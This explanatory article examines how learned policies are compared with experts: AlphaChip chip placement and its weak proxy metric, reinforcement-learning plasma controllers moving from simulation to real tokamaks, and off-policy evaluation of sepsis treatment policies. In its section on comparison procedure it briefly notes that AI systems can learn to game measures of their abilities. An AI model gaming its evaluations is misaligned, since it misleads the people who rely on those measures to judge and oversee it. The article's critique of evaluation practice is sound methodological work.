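| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | Under 12 hours' work |

AlphaChip easily beats the human expert on the proxy, but its finished layout needs 28% more wire than the expert's and has total slack more than four times as bad. Cadence's placer needs the least wire of all.

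The formula shows where AlphaChip's lead comes from. With both weights at 0.5, its cost is

0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970

and the human's is

0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263

The human's layout has the better wirelength term, but AlphaChip's does better on density and congestion, which together make up more than nine-tenths of each layout's proxy total. Those two terms are meant to prevent layouts that cannot be wired. The software wired both layouts without breaking any design rules, so the proxy had penalized the human's layout for a problem that did not occur.

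In this example, ranking the five methods by proxy cost almost reverses their ranking by slack. This reversal is partly due to chance. In the 7 nm version of BlackParrot, annealing beats AlphaChip on proxy cost, wirelength and slack.

Results also vary by chance from run to run. In the 2023 study, 18 training runs of an earlier version on the 45 nm BlackParrot averaged 37.9 metres of wire, with a standard deviation of 3.0 metres. The human's layout used 25.9 metres, which is far outside that spread. Total slack averaged −1,346 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 915, so a lucky run might come close to the human's figure. The difference in wire is therefore much better established than the difference in slack.

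To test the proxy more generally, Cheng and colleagues took 30 of the policy's better layouts for Ariane, a smaller processor, in 7 nm. They compared the ranking by proxy cost with the ranking by each final result, using Kendall's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. The coefficient was 0.40 for wire, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total slack. Leaving ties aside, 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs of layouts, and 0.09 means that they agree on about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

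Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies are normal in machine learning. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word, which is only loosely related to being useful. They also object to the cut-off, because excluding poor layouts hides any ability the proxy has to distinguish them from good ones. Both points are reasonable defences of training on the proxy, but they do not make it a good test. A claim to beat expert designers depends on comparing good layouts with one another, and among those the proxy predicts timing poorly.

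### Computing

The last column of the BlackParrot table counts one GPU as ten CPUs, a conversion taken from the *Nature* paper. Excluding Google's pre-training, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as Cadence's placer. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

A comparison can mislead if either method gets too little computing. Annealing keeps improving the longer it runs, so a learned policy that beats a short annealing run may have won only because it had more computing. Google objected that the 2023 study gave the policy too little. In the second study, the policy had far more computing than any other method but still lost to annealing in six of nine cases on the objective it was trained to minimize. This is stronger evidence against the policy than a loss with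 equal computing would have been.

### Results that favour AlphaChip

The updated assessment covers nine cases, with three designs in each of three technologies. The pre-trained policy had better total slack than annealing in six cases and a lower proxy cost than the human expert in all nine. On Ariane, it used less wire than the human in two of the three technologies, including 14% less in 7 nm, although the human's timing was better. On the largest design, MemPool Group, in 45 nm, it beat annealing on both proxy cost and wire.

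Pre-training sometimes determined whether the network found a layout at all. Cheng and colleagues built a test with 532 macros from four copies of Google's public block. A network trained from scratch found no layout for it, but Google's pre-trained network did. Annealing found a slightly better one in about a twentieth of the time. On the ordinary Ariane design, the network took about as long to reach a good layout without pre-training as with it. Google's follow-up work had reported that starting from scratch took five times as long.

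### What production use shows

Google has put AlphaChip's layouts into chips that it manufactures in large numbers. Goldie and colleagues count 10 layouts in one generation of the TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, as well as 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. The chip company MediaTek has also extended the method for its own designs. Goldie and colleagues write that it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even though the policy was already beating human designers on the metrics.

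Markov suggests that a company may use its own tool even when the tool is inferior, and may confine it to blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because, they say, Google cares far more about the efficiency of its chips than about a research paper. They are probably right about Google's motives. A block that goes into a TPU has passed all of the manufacturer's and design team's checks, so production use is very good evidence that the tool's layouts are usable. The growing number of these blocks also suggests that engineers who had a choice chose the tool's layouts more often.

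None of this shows how the best alternative would have done on the same blocks. A layout can be better than one by Google's designers and still be worse than one from well-tuned annealing. The published counts do not include the scores of the layouts the team rejected.

In their reply, Goldie and colleagues describe a comparison of the right kind, which Google ran in May 2020. AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers each laid out the same 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts on their final results without knowing which method had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. Against one commercial placer, AlphaChip won on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against the other, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4.

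This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, and it conflicts with the San Diego results. Google's blocks may suit the policy better than the public designs do, or the commercial tools may have needed more careful settings. Outsiders cannot tell, because the licences for commercial tools forbid publishing such comparisons and the blocks are secret. The published account of the study does not mention annealing.

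### Developments in 2026

By late 2026 no independent group had published a successful replication of the *Nature* results, and Google had not released a comparison with the strongest older methods on public designs. In November, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its general-purpose models had improved circuits inside its Jalapeño chip. That is a different task from placing macros, so it isn't evidence for or against AlphaChip's layouts being better.

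A contest held in 2026 came closer to a fair test by avoiding secret test cases and unequal running times. The trading firm Hudson River Trading and a start-up called Partcl invited teams to place macros on public IBM circuits, without overlaps and within a fixed running time. However, the contest still scored entries by proxy cost, which the San Diego group had found to be a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality. *How team Archgen Ranked First*, by the winning entrant naveenvenkat, reports an average score of 0.9507.

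### A procedure for the comparison

The first step is to write down, before training begins, which final results matter, and then to score every method on them. For a chip, these are routed wirelength, power and timing after the whole design process, with the proxy reported separately. If a policy beats other methods on the proxy but does worse on the final results, as on BlackParrot, more training against the same proxy may not help. The problem is harder with AI systems that learn to game measures of their abilities.

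The comparison should include the strongest method that does not learn, set up by someone who wants it to win. Researchers who develop a new method have little reason to spend months improving a competing one, and the annealing program in the *Nature* paper lacked two useful kinds of move until other people added them. Comparing against human experts alone is not enough, because an existing program may already outperform them. For the same reason, a new plasma controller has to be compared with the conventional controller already in use on the machine.

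Each method should have the same computing budget, or the report should show how its results improve as the budget grows. The budget should include pre-training, though a company that reuses one network on many chips can fairly divide that computation among them. Each method also needs several runs. Cheng and colleagues trained the policy on the 7 nm Ariane three times with the same random seed, and total slack was −164, −228 and −355 nanoseconds. A developer who reported only the best of several runs could make the program look twice as good as one who ran it once.

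Finally, other people need the test cases, code and settings. Google could reasonably criticise some choices in the San Diego group's first study. Because much of the work was public, the criticism led to a better experiment, and the group reported a new result on starting positions that favoured Google. Where the designs must stay secret, an outside laboratory could repeat Google's blind ranking on blocks that the developers had not selected. The comparison would include annealing, and the laboratory would need the software companies' permission to publish the scores.

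## Testing plasma controllers in simulation before the real machine

A bad plasma controller can damage a fusion machine within milliseconds, so its developers have to find most of its faults in a simulator. But the controller may come to depend on details of the simulator that the real machine doesn't share. Engineers call the difference between its behaviour in the simulator and on the real machine the *sim-to-real gap*.

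### What the controller has to do

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel for fusion research. Magnetic fields inside it hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. During each experiment, or shot, a controller sets the voltages of the magnetic coils to keep the plasma's electric current, position and shape on target.

A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts up or down by a distance z<sub>0</sub>, the drift grows with time t as

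z(t) = z<sub>0</sub>e<sup>γt</sup>

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reports a growth rate γ of about 1,400 per second for one plasma controlled in the study. At that rate, a drift of 1 millimetre grows to 2.7 millimetres after 0.7 milliseconds and 16 millimetres after 2 milliseconds. Losing control can cause a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that ends the shot and can put heavy loads on the vessel. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent shots on EXL-50U, a Chinese machine, disrupted. Loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions.

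No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly. Sensors around the vessel measure the magnetic field, and a reconstruction program calculates the shape that best fits the readings. In the conventional design, engineers first work out the coil currents that should produce the desired plasma. They then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's current, height and horizontal position. These are usually PID loops. If e is the difference between the target and the measurement, a PID loop sets its output to

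K<sub>P</sub>e + K<sub>I</sub>∫e dt + K<sub>D</sub> de/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and engineers choose a constant for each. An outer loop uses the reconstruction program to correct the plasma's shape. This usually works well, but the loops must not interfere with one another, and each new shape requires a lot of new design work.

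### Preparing a policy for TCV

Degrave's team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced all of these loops with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The team trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then ran it on the machine without further training.

The simulator calculates the currents in the coils and the vessel, and finds the plasma shape at which the magnetic forces balance the pressure. It uses three adjustable numbers to describe the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure, and how strongly its current concentrates in the middle, instead of modeling how heat and current spread through the plasma.

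These three quantities vary on the real machine, and the policy has no direct measurements of them. Degrave and colleagues therefore drew new values at the start of every simulated run, from ranges they had found in past experiments. They used a log-uniform distribution, in which a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The policy was not given the values, so it could earn a high reward only by acting in ways that worked across the whole range.

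The simulated hardware also had to be as slow and noisy as the real hardware, because a late correction can make an oscillation worse. The team analysed TCV's sensor readings during a steady plasma and added matching delay and random noise to the simulated readings. They also gave the simulated power supplies a delay and a constant error, both estimated from data, plus a random offset in each run.

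The team knew the simulator was wrong in some conditions, and a policy trained in them would learn incorrect physics. They ended a training run whenever it reached those conditions and gave the policy a large penalty. They enforced operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, in the same way. They also discouraged coil currents near zero, where TCV's power supplies sometimes stick.

The last check before a shot was whether the policy ran fast enough. Each control cycle lasts 100 microseconds and other tasks take up half of it, so the policy network is fairly small, with about 266,000 parameters. A network nearly three times as large helped to train it but never runs on the machine. The team compiled each policy for TCV's processor and ran an automated benchmark to confirm that it always finished within 50 microseconds.

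A conventional controller started every shot, then handed control of the plasma to the policy at a set time, which was 0.0872 seconds into the shot in the first test. The simulated runs began from the plasma's state at that time, which the team had reconstructed from an earlier shot, so the policy took over in conditions close to those it had trained in.

### What the TCV shots established

In the first test, the policy had to raise the current in the plasma, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 centimetres, change the shape of its boundary and return it to its starting condition. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes in current and 2 centimetres in shape reasonable. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In four harder shots, the largest typical errors were 3.5 kiloamperes and 1.6 centimetres, also within those tolerances.

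The shape figures come from the reconstruction program, which typically agrees with camera images to within about 1 centimetre. An error of 0.75 centimetres is therefore about as small as this method can reliably detect, but still good evidence that the policy met the 2-centimetre tolerance.

Degrave and colleagues report no shots in which a conventional controller was given the same targets, so the experiment did not show that the policy was more accurate than one. They mostly argue that the policy saves design work. They held two plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds, mainly by changing the reward and the simulated starting state. They say existing methods could probably do this too, but only after a great deal of engineering.

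A follow-up study on TCV, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), showed how misleading a simulated score can be. The team tested three policies on the simple task of holding a plasma steady for one second.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 | 1.209 | 1.8 |
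| Retrained with updated software | 0.350 | 0.698 | 2.0 |
| Trained with a stricter shape reward | 0.178 | 0.863 | 4.8 |

The first improvement carried over to the machine. The second, a stricter reward, halved the simulated error, but the real error went up. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance in that shot was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the third policy performed worse under those conditions. The team ran only one shot per policy, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Even so, by this stage the team could no longer use the simulator to predict which of two good policies would do better on TCV.

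In a harder test, the policy had to bring two X-points close together. An X-point is a place where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, and it determines where exhaust particles leave. A stricter reward cut the X-point error from 3.66 centimetres in an earlier shot to 1.74 centimetres. But the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover, and the error figure covers only the time before the policy lost control.

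### Two simulators, then DIII-D

The next large set of tests took place on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a simulator called NSFsim, which also models temperature and density. Their software let a policy take over partway through a shot, so they could run their tests at the end of shots meant for other research.

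The team removed the conventional safeguards gradually. In the first test, a separate fast control loop for vertical position stayed on. In the next shot, the policy controlled the plasma for three seconds, although no training run had lasted longer than one second. The team switched off the fast loop during that shot, and control did not get worse.

In the first round, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Its pressure was higher than in the reference shot, and the policy was driving 15% less current through the coils. The simulated plasma had no extra heating, so the policy had been trained mostly on cooling plasmas. For the second round, Subbotin and colleagues used measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor, and held them constant within each run. The errors no longer grew with pressure, and in most of 11 shots the boundary was on average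 less than 1.2 centimetres from its target. The X-point was still typically about 4 centimetres too high or too low. The researchers attribute this to the current near the plasma's edge, whose distribution their training did not control.

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, much the same team (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to move between 120 plasma shapes from past shots, giving it a new target every quarter of a second. They tested it in NSFsim, in a second simulator called GSevolve, and on DIII-D. A policy that has learned to exploit a quirk of one simulator will probably do worse in another. GSevolve also connects to DIII-D's control software, so the *incumbent controller*, the conventional one already in use, could attempt the same targets.

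In the table, shape error is the average distance of eight boundary points from their targets. Discharge 205576 held one shape throughout, and 205580 had two targets in turn. All distances are in centimetres.

| Controller and place | 205576: shape | 205576: X-point | 205580, first target: shape | 205580, first target: X-point | 205580, second target: shape | 205580, second target: X-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
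| Policy, NSFsim | 4.02 | 1.03 | 4.19 | 1.47 | 5.59 | 2.08 |
| Policy, GSevolve | 4.50 | 2.76 | 3.42 | 2.50 | 3.73 | 2.63 |
| Incumbent, GSevolve | 1.87 | 1.04 | 2.73 | 1.42 | 2.65 | 2.76 |
| Policy, DIII-D | 3.41 | 6.91 | 2.58 | 2.80 | 3.16 | 4.15 |

For discharge 205576, the X-point error was 1.03 centimetres in the training simulator, 2.76 in the second simulator and 6.91 on the real machine. The second simulator predicted some of the increase, but the real error was still two and a half times its prediction.

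The average shape error would have hidden the problem, because it was lower on the machine than in either simulator. The X-point is one of the eight points in that average. The other seven were off by

(8 × 3.41 − 6.91)/7 = 2.9 centimetres

on average, against more than 4 in both simulators. The policy's reward does reveal the fault. It converts each error d, in centimetres, into a score

φ(d) = 2/(1 + 19<sup>d/8</sup>)

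which is 1 for no error and 0.1 for an error of 8 centimetres. On the machine the shape scores 0.44 and the X-point 0.15. The reward gives more weight to the lower score, so the total is 0.20, compared with 0.42 in NSFsim.

### The suggested cause

Sorokin and colleagues offer one possible explanation. DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a constant error, and engineers have calibrated the machine's reconstruction program to compensate for it. The incumbent controller gets the plasma's shape from that program, so the error would not affect it. The learned policy reads the raw signals, which on the real machine would differ from those it was trained on.

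This is plausible, and it would explain why neither simulator predicted the problem. But on the first target of discharge 205580, the X-point error on the machine was 2.80 centimetres, close to the 2.50 in GSevolve. A constant sensor error would therefore have to affect one target much more than another, which is possible with a neural network but not demonstrated in the published results. The edge current that the same group blamed in 2025 could also have contributed. One way to test the sensor explanation would be to measure the offset, add it to the simulated sensors and see whether the 6.91-centimetre error reappears.

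Other tokamak teams have traced part of the gap between simulation and experiment to measurements. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy that controlled how fast different parts of a plasma rotated. On the real machine, it followed its targets but with a persistent error. Its commands also differed in size from those in simulation, mainly because the simulator and the experiment took the rotation profile from different sources. To address this kind of mismatch, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) proposes converting the clean signals that researchers reconstruct after a shot into the rougher ones available during it, then training on those. Its results so far come from simulated tokamaks.

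A second simulator can only reveal errors that it does not share with the first. In the 2025 work, NSFsim and GSevolve used the same model of DIII-D's power supplies, so using both would not have revealed an error in that model.

### Tolerance of failed sensors

In GSevolve, the incumbent controller had a lower shape error than the learned policy on all three targets. For discharge 205576, the incumbent's error was 1.87 centimetres and the policy's was 4.50. Engineers had tuned the incumbent for that operating point, so it is a demanding baseline, and it is also the baseline that matters to DIII-D's operators. No matching comparison exists on the real machine because the incumbent's shots had different targets.

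Instead, the policy offers tolerance of failed sensors. Magnetic sensors on a tokamak often break, and with the conventional design, engineers have to adjust the reconstruction by hand for each new pattern of failures. When training their policy, Sorokin and colleagues gave each of 114 sensors a 30% chance of being switched off in every run. They replaced a missing sensor's reading with its average value and gave the policy no indication of which sensors were missing.

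They then tested policies in NSFsim without the 33 sensors that were out of use at DIII-D. The policy trained with 30% of sensors missing had an average shape error of 4.1 centimetres, 0.7 more than one trained for exactly those 33 failures, which had an error of 3.4. Training with 10% missing gave an error of 5.4 centimetres. Training with 50% missing gave 3.9, slightly lower than with 30%, but for some shapes that policy lost the X-point altogether.

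The evidence for this advantage is still incomplete. The incumbent controller was not tested in the same way with sensors missing, so nobody has measured how much worse it would do. On DIII-D, the team knew before each shot which sensors were out, and the list did not change during the shot. The word "arbitrary" in the title also somewhat overstates the result, since the shape error rose to 8.1 centimetres in simulation when only about half of the sensors, chosen at random, were left.

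### Checking the simulator against past shots

Developers can also test the simulator itself. Xing and colleagues ran EXL-50U's ordinary PID controller in their simulator and compared the results with recordings of real shots. At first, the simulated plasma in one shot tended to swing widely or escape control, although the real plasma had not. The match improved after they added realistic noise and multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one shot and 2.3 for another. These factors are large and differ between shots, so they may be compensating for another error in the model.

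On HL-3, another Chinese tokamak, the simulator is itself a neural network. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) set aside 120 of 832 past shots to check its predictions and trained it on the rest. The learned policy then took over from the PID controller for 400 milliseconds of a real shot, with a 30-millisecond transition at each end. Afterward, the team replayed the experiment in the simulator and compared the prediction with what the plasma had done. In a shot with a new target shape, the predicted and actual behavior followed the same trend.

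A simulator built from data is reliable only near that data. When Wu and colleagues trained theirs on plasma currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes and tested it on a 700-kiloampere shot, its prediction was off by about 153 kiloamperes. Adding two to four shots at the higher current to the training data cut the average error by 90%. A team may therefore need only a few real shots to extend its simulator's range, but someone has to run them with a controller they already trust.

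### Limits missing from training

A simulator can reproduce the plasma well and still omit a rule that the machine enforces. On EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, a PID controller handed over to a learned policy three seconds into a shot. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, Wang and Wang report that the policy quickly reduced the errors. After 2.06 seconds, the machine's protection system ended the shot because the current in one coil had passed 12.5 kiloamperes, which the team had not foreseen in training. Rescaling and filtering the policy's inputs let it complete a shot, but the error in the magnetic field at the X-point more than tripled. Wang and Wang call the fix provisional. They say the policy is more accurate than PID control but give no PID figures for comparison.

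In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to keep the plasma's pressure high on the DIII-D tokamak without causing a tearing instability. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which often leads to a disruption. The policy chose only the total heating power and one feature of the plasma's shape. Conventional control loops turned those choices into coil currents and settings for individual heating beams.

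The training environment was a neural network that had learned from past shots to predict the plasma's pressure β and its risk of tearing T, a number from 0 to 1, 25 milliseconds ahead. For a chosen threshold k, the reward was

β if T < k, and k − T otherwise

With the risk threshold k set at 0.5, a pressure of 2 earns a reward of 2 if the predicted risk is 0.4, but −0.1 if the risk is 0.6. The policy therefore learns to raise the pressure only as far as it can while keeping the predicted risk below k.

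The team compared the policy with two shots under conventional control. One aimed for a pressure of 2.3 and disrupted, and the other aimed for 1.7 and stayed stable. With k at 0.5, the policy kept the plasma stable to the planned end of the shot and achieved more pressure over time than the stable reference. A policy with k at 0.7 also lasted to the end.

The most cautious policy, with k at 0.2, ended in a disruption. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds' warning and the policy commanded less heating, but the heating was already at the minimum the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. The training had not included this limit. On TCV, the limits that ended real shots had also ended simulated ones. Both failures suggest going through the machine's protection settings one by one before training starts.

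Seo and colleagues also report that all but one of the session's earlier shots disrupted, while only two disrupted once the policy was in use. This comparison overstates the policy's benefit, because the earlier group includes shots in which the instability began before the policy could take over. They show that the estimated risk stayed low too, but that estimate comes from the predictor the policy trained against, so the plasma's survival to the end of the shot is better evidence.

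### What persuaded physicists, and what keeps conventional controllers in use

Most recorded opinions from physicists about these policies come from the teams that built them. Physicists' actions are easier to judge. After the TCV result, groups at DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U let learned policies control real plasmas. The TCV team had measured its results with a reconstruction program that physicists already used to evaluate shots, and the policies could produce unusual shapes with little redesign. Handing over control only briefly also made it easier to agree to a test. At DIII-D, a failure near the end of a shot did little harm to other researchers' work.

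Physicists consider these policies worth testing but have not generally adopted them for routine use. According to Xing and colleagues, PID and similar loops remain the standard for vertical control on most machines. Tracey and colleagues, who favour learned control, say three drawbacks have limited its use: it is hard to write a reward that produces accurate control, training takes a long time, and errors persist when the plasma should have settled.

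The persistent errors follow from the design. Suppose holding a plasma on target takes a constant 10 volts more than it did in simulation. A policy that receives only the latest readings supplies extra voltage only while they show an error, so some error remains. A PID loop avoids this because its integral term keeps growing until the error is gone. Tracey and colleagues gave their policy the average past error as an extra input, which greatly reduced the lasting error in plasma current in simulation.

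Xing and colleagues tried a similar addition, the accumulated error, in a simulated shot that their policy had not trained on. On an error measure that counts late errors more heavily, the policy scored 14.1 without the addition and 3.1 with it, compared with 6.7 for the PID controller. With the addition, the policy also used less coil voltage than the PID controller. The PID settings were not the ones Xing and colleagues had used to reproduce real shots, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On the real machine, the policy controlled more than ten shots. In seven representative ones, it was about as accurate as the PID controller, with typical errors of 1 to 5 millimetres, and it used less coil effort. This reduction in effort is the clearest advantage over an existing controller that any of these teams has measured on a real plasma.

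Wiring changes are also a practical obstacle. At DIII-D, each of the 2025 policies works with only one arrangement of the wiring between coils and power supplies, which operators sometimes change between shots. Training is now faster. It took one to three days on TCV in 2022, but 22 minutes on HL-3 once the learned simulator was ready. Researchers are also still working on policies that tolerate errors in the simulator. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, suggest that their policy could transfer to a real tokamak, but they have tested it only in simulation.

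Even an accurate policy would need a conventional controller to start the plasma before the policy could take over. Degrave and colleagues also say that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions needs a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction, is such a machine. According to Seo and colleagues, even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts that face its plasma.

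## Comparing the policy with experts in recorded data and live trials

Simulators of sick patients are not as good as physicists' simulators of plasma, and testing an unproven treatment policy on patients could kill some of them. But hospitals have years of records of what doctors did and what happened next. Comparing a policy with experts in these records is cheap and harms nobody. A live trial costs more, but it tests the policy in situations that result from its own earlier decisions.

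### Estimating a policy's results from records

A medical record shows what happened after the doctor's choice. If the policy would have chosen differently, nothing in the record shows how the patient would have done. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to get round this by counting mainly the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. In the basic version, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, each patient has an importance weight:

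w = (p<sub>1</sub>/q<sub>1</sub>) × (p<sub>2</sub>/q<sub>2</sub>) × … × (p<sub>T</sub>/q<sub>T</sub>)

Here p<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step t, and q<sub>t</sub> is the probability that a doctor would. The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the outcome, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death.

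Suppose doctors give a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, and 15 of the 20 survive. To evaluate a policy that always gives the drug, each of those 20 patients gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the other 80 get a weight of zero. The estimate is therefore that 15 × 5 = 75 of the 100 would survive under the policy. This is fair if the doctors chose the 20 roughly at random, but too high if they chose the healthier patients.

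When treatment involves several decisions in a row, few patient records match the policy at every step. If doctors choose the policy's preferred treatment 10% of the time at each step, the chance that a record matches over ten steps is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. A matching record would have a weight of ten billion, and all the others would have a weight of zero. Even if doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one record in a thousand matches over ten steps. Off-policy evaluation therefore works best for policies that closely resemble what the experts do, and those policies are the least likely to be much better than the experts.

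Many researchers divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of real outcomes but introduces a bias, and if only three patients match, the estimate is still an average of three outcomes. Hospitals also don't record the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment, so researchers have to estimate it. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) used four different statistical models of doctors' choices to evaluate the same sepsis policy.

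### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree widely about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to choose them. They sorted patients into 750 states, and every four hours the policy chose one of 25 dose combinations, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death.

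Komorowski and colleagues built the policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. They concluded that the value of the policy's treatments was "on average reliably higher than the human clinicians". They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to those the policy would have chosen.

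The estimate of 84.5 looks too high. If each survivor counts as +100 and each death as −100, an average of 84.5 means that fewer than 8% of patients die, ignoring the discount on later outcomes. The actual hospital mortality in the test group was 16.4%, so the policy would have had to halve deaths just by adjusting two treatments that doctors were already using.

### Why the estimate was unreliable

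Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, had described the problem five months earlier. They trained a similar policy on one of the same databases, also with 750 patient states. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

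One estimate ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients who match that policy are those who received neither drug, and most of them were already less ill. Another estimate, from a model of how patients respond to treatment, gave the learned policy a value of about 70 on a scale where 50 already meant that nobody died.

The finding about matching doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose the policy recommended, and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. They got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, and most of the recommended doses were tiny by comparison, so a large gap mainly meant that the patient was very ill.

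Learned policies can also prefer a rare treatment just because a few patients happened to survive it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 critique by Gottesman and colleagues that describes this problem. Among severely ill patients, common treatments have reliably poor results because the patients are so ill, so a rare treatment with a few chance survivors may look better. Gottesman and colleagues' own policies recommended minimal treatment for some of the sickest patients, which made little clinical sense.

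In 2019 Russell Jeter and others published a critique of the AI Clinician. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the method favours the no-drug policy by keeping only the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy could not have benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors do. This is a good answer to the claim that the policy had simply learned to withhold treatment. But patients who happen to match a more active policy may be unusual in other ways, as the 25 patients with short stays were.

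They also wrote that the policy avoids rare treatments, because in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommends. That would be reassuring for a single decision, but if 5% of patients match the policy at each of three decisions, only one in 8,000 matches it at all three. In the other 237 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received the recommended treatment.

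Their simulated patients died at almost exactly the same rate as the real ones, 22.47% against 22.5%. However, the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the result does not test the model's predictions for the treatments the policy would choose. Komorowski and colleagues said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on new patients.

### What has followed since

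Researchers still can't recover the missing information from the records, but they have become better at measuring how much is missing. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from hospital records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, and the records contain enough cases for only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment. The environment uses made-up effects for the rest.

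By default, it assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones in that state. Under this rule, a policy that picks treatments at random scores 0.780, almost the same as the doctors' 0.782. If every rare treatment instead kills the patient, the random policy scores 0.008 and the doctors 0.416. Neither assumption is realistic, but Alif and colleagues use the second as a lower limit L on a policy's true value. For an upper limit U, they assume that every rare treatment leads to survival. Policy A is then certain to beat policy B, as far as the rare treatments are concerned, if

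L(A) > U(B)

Among pairs where at least one policy used rare treatments, only 6.6% passed this test. In a separate comparison of 19 policies, none was certain to beat the doctors, or even the random policy. The 6.6% rises to 46.3% if we assume that rare treatments are no better than common ones, but half the additional pairs no longer pass if the rare treatments have even 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit. These limits also treat the recorded effects of the common treatments as exact. In simulations where those effects were estimated from data, about one in ten "certain" results was wrong.

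Evaluations on recorded data can be wrong in a way that no choice of weights would correct. The AI Clinician's data was divided into four-hour blocks, but doctors make decisions whenever they need to. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found, in a simulated trial, that policies trained on regular time steps like these adapt badly to irregular ones. Testing the policies on records divided into the same regular steps did not reveal the problem.

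A controller can outperform experts on average and still do worse in important cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's advice with the original decisions for 6,928 sepsis patients. The advice was better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. In six such cases, always following the advice would have produced the best treatment 31.8% of the time, while physicians who saw the same simple recommendations and decided for themselves chose it 56.3% of the time.

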